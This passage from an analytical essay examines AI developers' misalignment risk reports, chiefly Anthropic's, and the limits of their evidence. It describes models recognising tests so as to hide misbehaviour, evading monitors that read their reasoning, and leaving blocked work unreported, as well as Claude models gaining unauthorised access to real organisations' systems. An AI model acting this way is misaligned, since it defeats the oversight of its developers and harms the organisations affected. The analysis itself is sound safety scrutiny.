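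Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI speeding up research. As Cotra describes it, the company meets the threshold if it observes *or expects* overall progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and if automation of research plausibly explains the difference. In a securities filing in early November, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thought it already had. On 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. METR had also found it plausible that the company's July models had crossed its early warning threshold.

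A warning can reasonably rely on expectations, since one that waits for proof may come too late. Chan and Huamani (2026) point out in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had publicly asked the industry to slow down while METR's work was under way. A slower pace would help with either standard of alignment, because it would leave more time for research at each level of capability.

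### What developers claim about their models

Companies that sell AI make claims about named models rather than claiming to have aligned arbitrarily capable systems, and the wording has changed as the models have improved. In a pilot report on sabotage risk, Anthropic (2025) mainly used evidence about Claude Opus 4 and specified the conditions under which the same argument would cover a later model. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) quotes the risk rating as very low but not negligible. In a later update on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic judged the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". The latest report in this series is Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings had risen from "very low"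 to "low".

| Report | Models | Rating of the risk | Later models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 pilot | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Very low but not negligible | The argument extends to models that meet its conditions; Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 do not |
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview update | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than before | Work on mitigations must speed up to keep risks low |
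| Anthropic, August 2026 | Mainly Claude Mythos 5 and the internal "Model 2" | Low | Outside the assessment, except for harm that present models could do to their successors |

The August report, according to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*, defines misalignment as a property of a particular computation in a particular context. The computation is misaligned if it could influence the model's output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's constitution. This definition doesn't depend on what the model would do if it were more capable or had unlimited power. It instead assumes an idealised observer, who may need tools for reading the network that do not exist yet.

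Anthropic then divides the risk by whether it already knows about a kind of misalignment, and whether that kind appears across many inputs or only in special contexts. For each category, it considers how likely the misalignment is, how much harm it would do, and how much of that harm the company's safeguards would fail to prevent. Many of these judgements rely on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight without leaving evidence. If this is true, Anthropic's failure to find a plot is good evidence that there is none.

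If the model has strong covert capabilities, several estimates fail together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dangerous kind of misalignment has a 5 per cent chance of existing and a 10 per cent chance of getting past the safeguards, for a combined risk of 0.5 per cent. Now suppose there is a one in ten chance that the model has strong covert capabilities, which would raise each figure to 50 per cent and the combined risk to 25 per cent. The overall risk is then 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 25 = 2.95 per cent, nearly six times the original figure. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if its claim about covert capabilities did, and the report's limitations include the possibility that these capabilities are stronger than the company believes.

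### When a model may know it is being tested

Test awareness weakens these claims, and more testing doesn't fix the problem. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 per cent of the situations it takes to be real and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 90 per cent of tests, only about 100 out of 1,000 can reveal the misbehaviour, and the developer has a 37 per cent chance of seeing none. If it recognises 99 per cent, that chance rises to 90 per cent. A more capable model is likely to recognise more tests, so the observed rate of misbehaviour could fall from one model to the next only because the newer model is better at recognising them.

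Anthropic argues that this kind of awareness only partly undermines its assessments, but acknowledges that the awareness may be more common than it thinks. Mowshowitz considers the problem more serious. Anthropic says its tests may miss misalignment that appears only in special contexts, and he points out that such a context could be the model's confidence that it isn't in a test, or an opportunity to gain a great deal. Those contexts matter most under Carlsmith's standard. Anthropic also has other evidence, including from monitoring how its staff use the models. This evidence is valuable because it comes from real situations, but most real work offers little opportunity for a catastrophe.

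A model can also do harm by mistaking the real world for a simulation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The evaluations had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. A model's belief that nothing is at stake does not protect the organisations whose systems it enters, even if a developer might excuse bad behaviour in a test on those grounds. A model that acts freely whenever it believes it is in a simulation is safe only if it is never wrong about that.

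The search for these incidents also shows how hard it is to be sure that nothing has happened. Anthropic first used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. That search missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no further cases as serious. The wider search is reassuring about that particular failure, but it came after the incidents, and Mowshowitz reasonably asks why anyone should assume the company would notice the next problem sooner.

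A separate incident occurred at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. The institute had deliberately allowed Claude Mythos 5 internet access while the model tried to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise's scope in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. Mythos 5 was one of the two main models in the August report, but Anthropic had not reviewed these transcripts when it published its rating.

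Outside reviewers have so far had limited means of checking that rating. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

OpenAI's claims are similarly specific. When it released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in November 2026, it reported that they scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of its alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. On two tests, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. In the system card, the safety document published with a model, OpenAI also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated and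 was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Its similar scores on the other tests are therefore weaker evidence of alignment than its predecessor's, because the newer model may be better at recognising when to behave well.

### Claims that cover the next model

A developer could try to make its claims last longer by stating when they stop applying, as Anthropic did in the 2025 pilot. Anyone can then ask whether a new model meets the conditions, and Anthropic found that two models released the same year did not. This works best if developers can measure capability on a single scale, which is often impossible. Mowshowitz notes that Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 on Anthropic's general capability index, or about a month of progress. But on a test of how well models could substitute for the company's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent and Mythos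 5 scored 50.3 per cent. Under a condition based on the general index, the two models might have counted as almost equal, even though the difference in research ability matters more for the risk of sabotaged research.

The August report covers a more limited period, ending on 15 July 2026. Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, which is close to Soares's worry. Mowshowitz would like future reports to estimate the risks from coming models as well. Anthropic already relies on expectations about coming models to decide whether AI is speeding up its research, but its misalignment rating applies only to models it has already built. When the company announced on 10 November that it had met its acceleration threshold, that rating was almost four months out of date, which amounts to nearly eight months of progress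 at twice the earlier pace.
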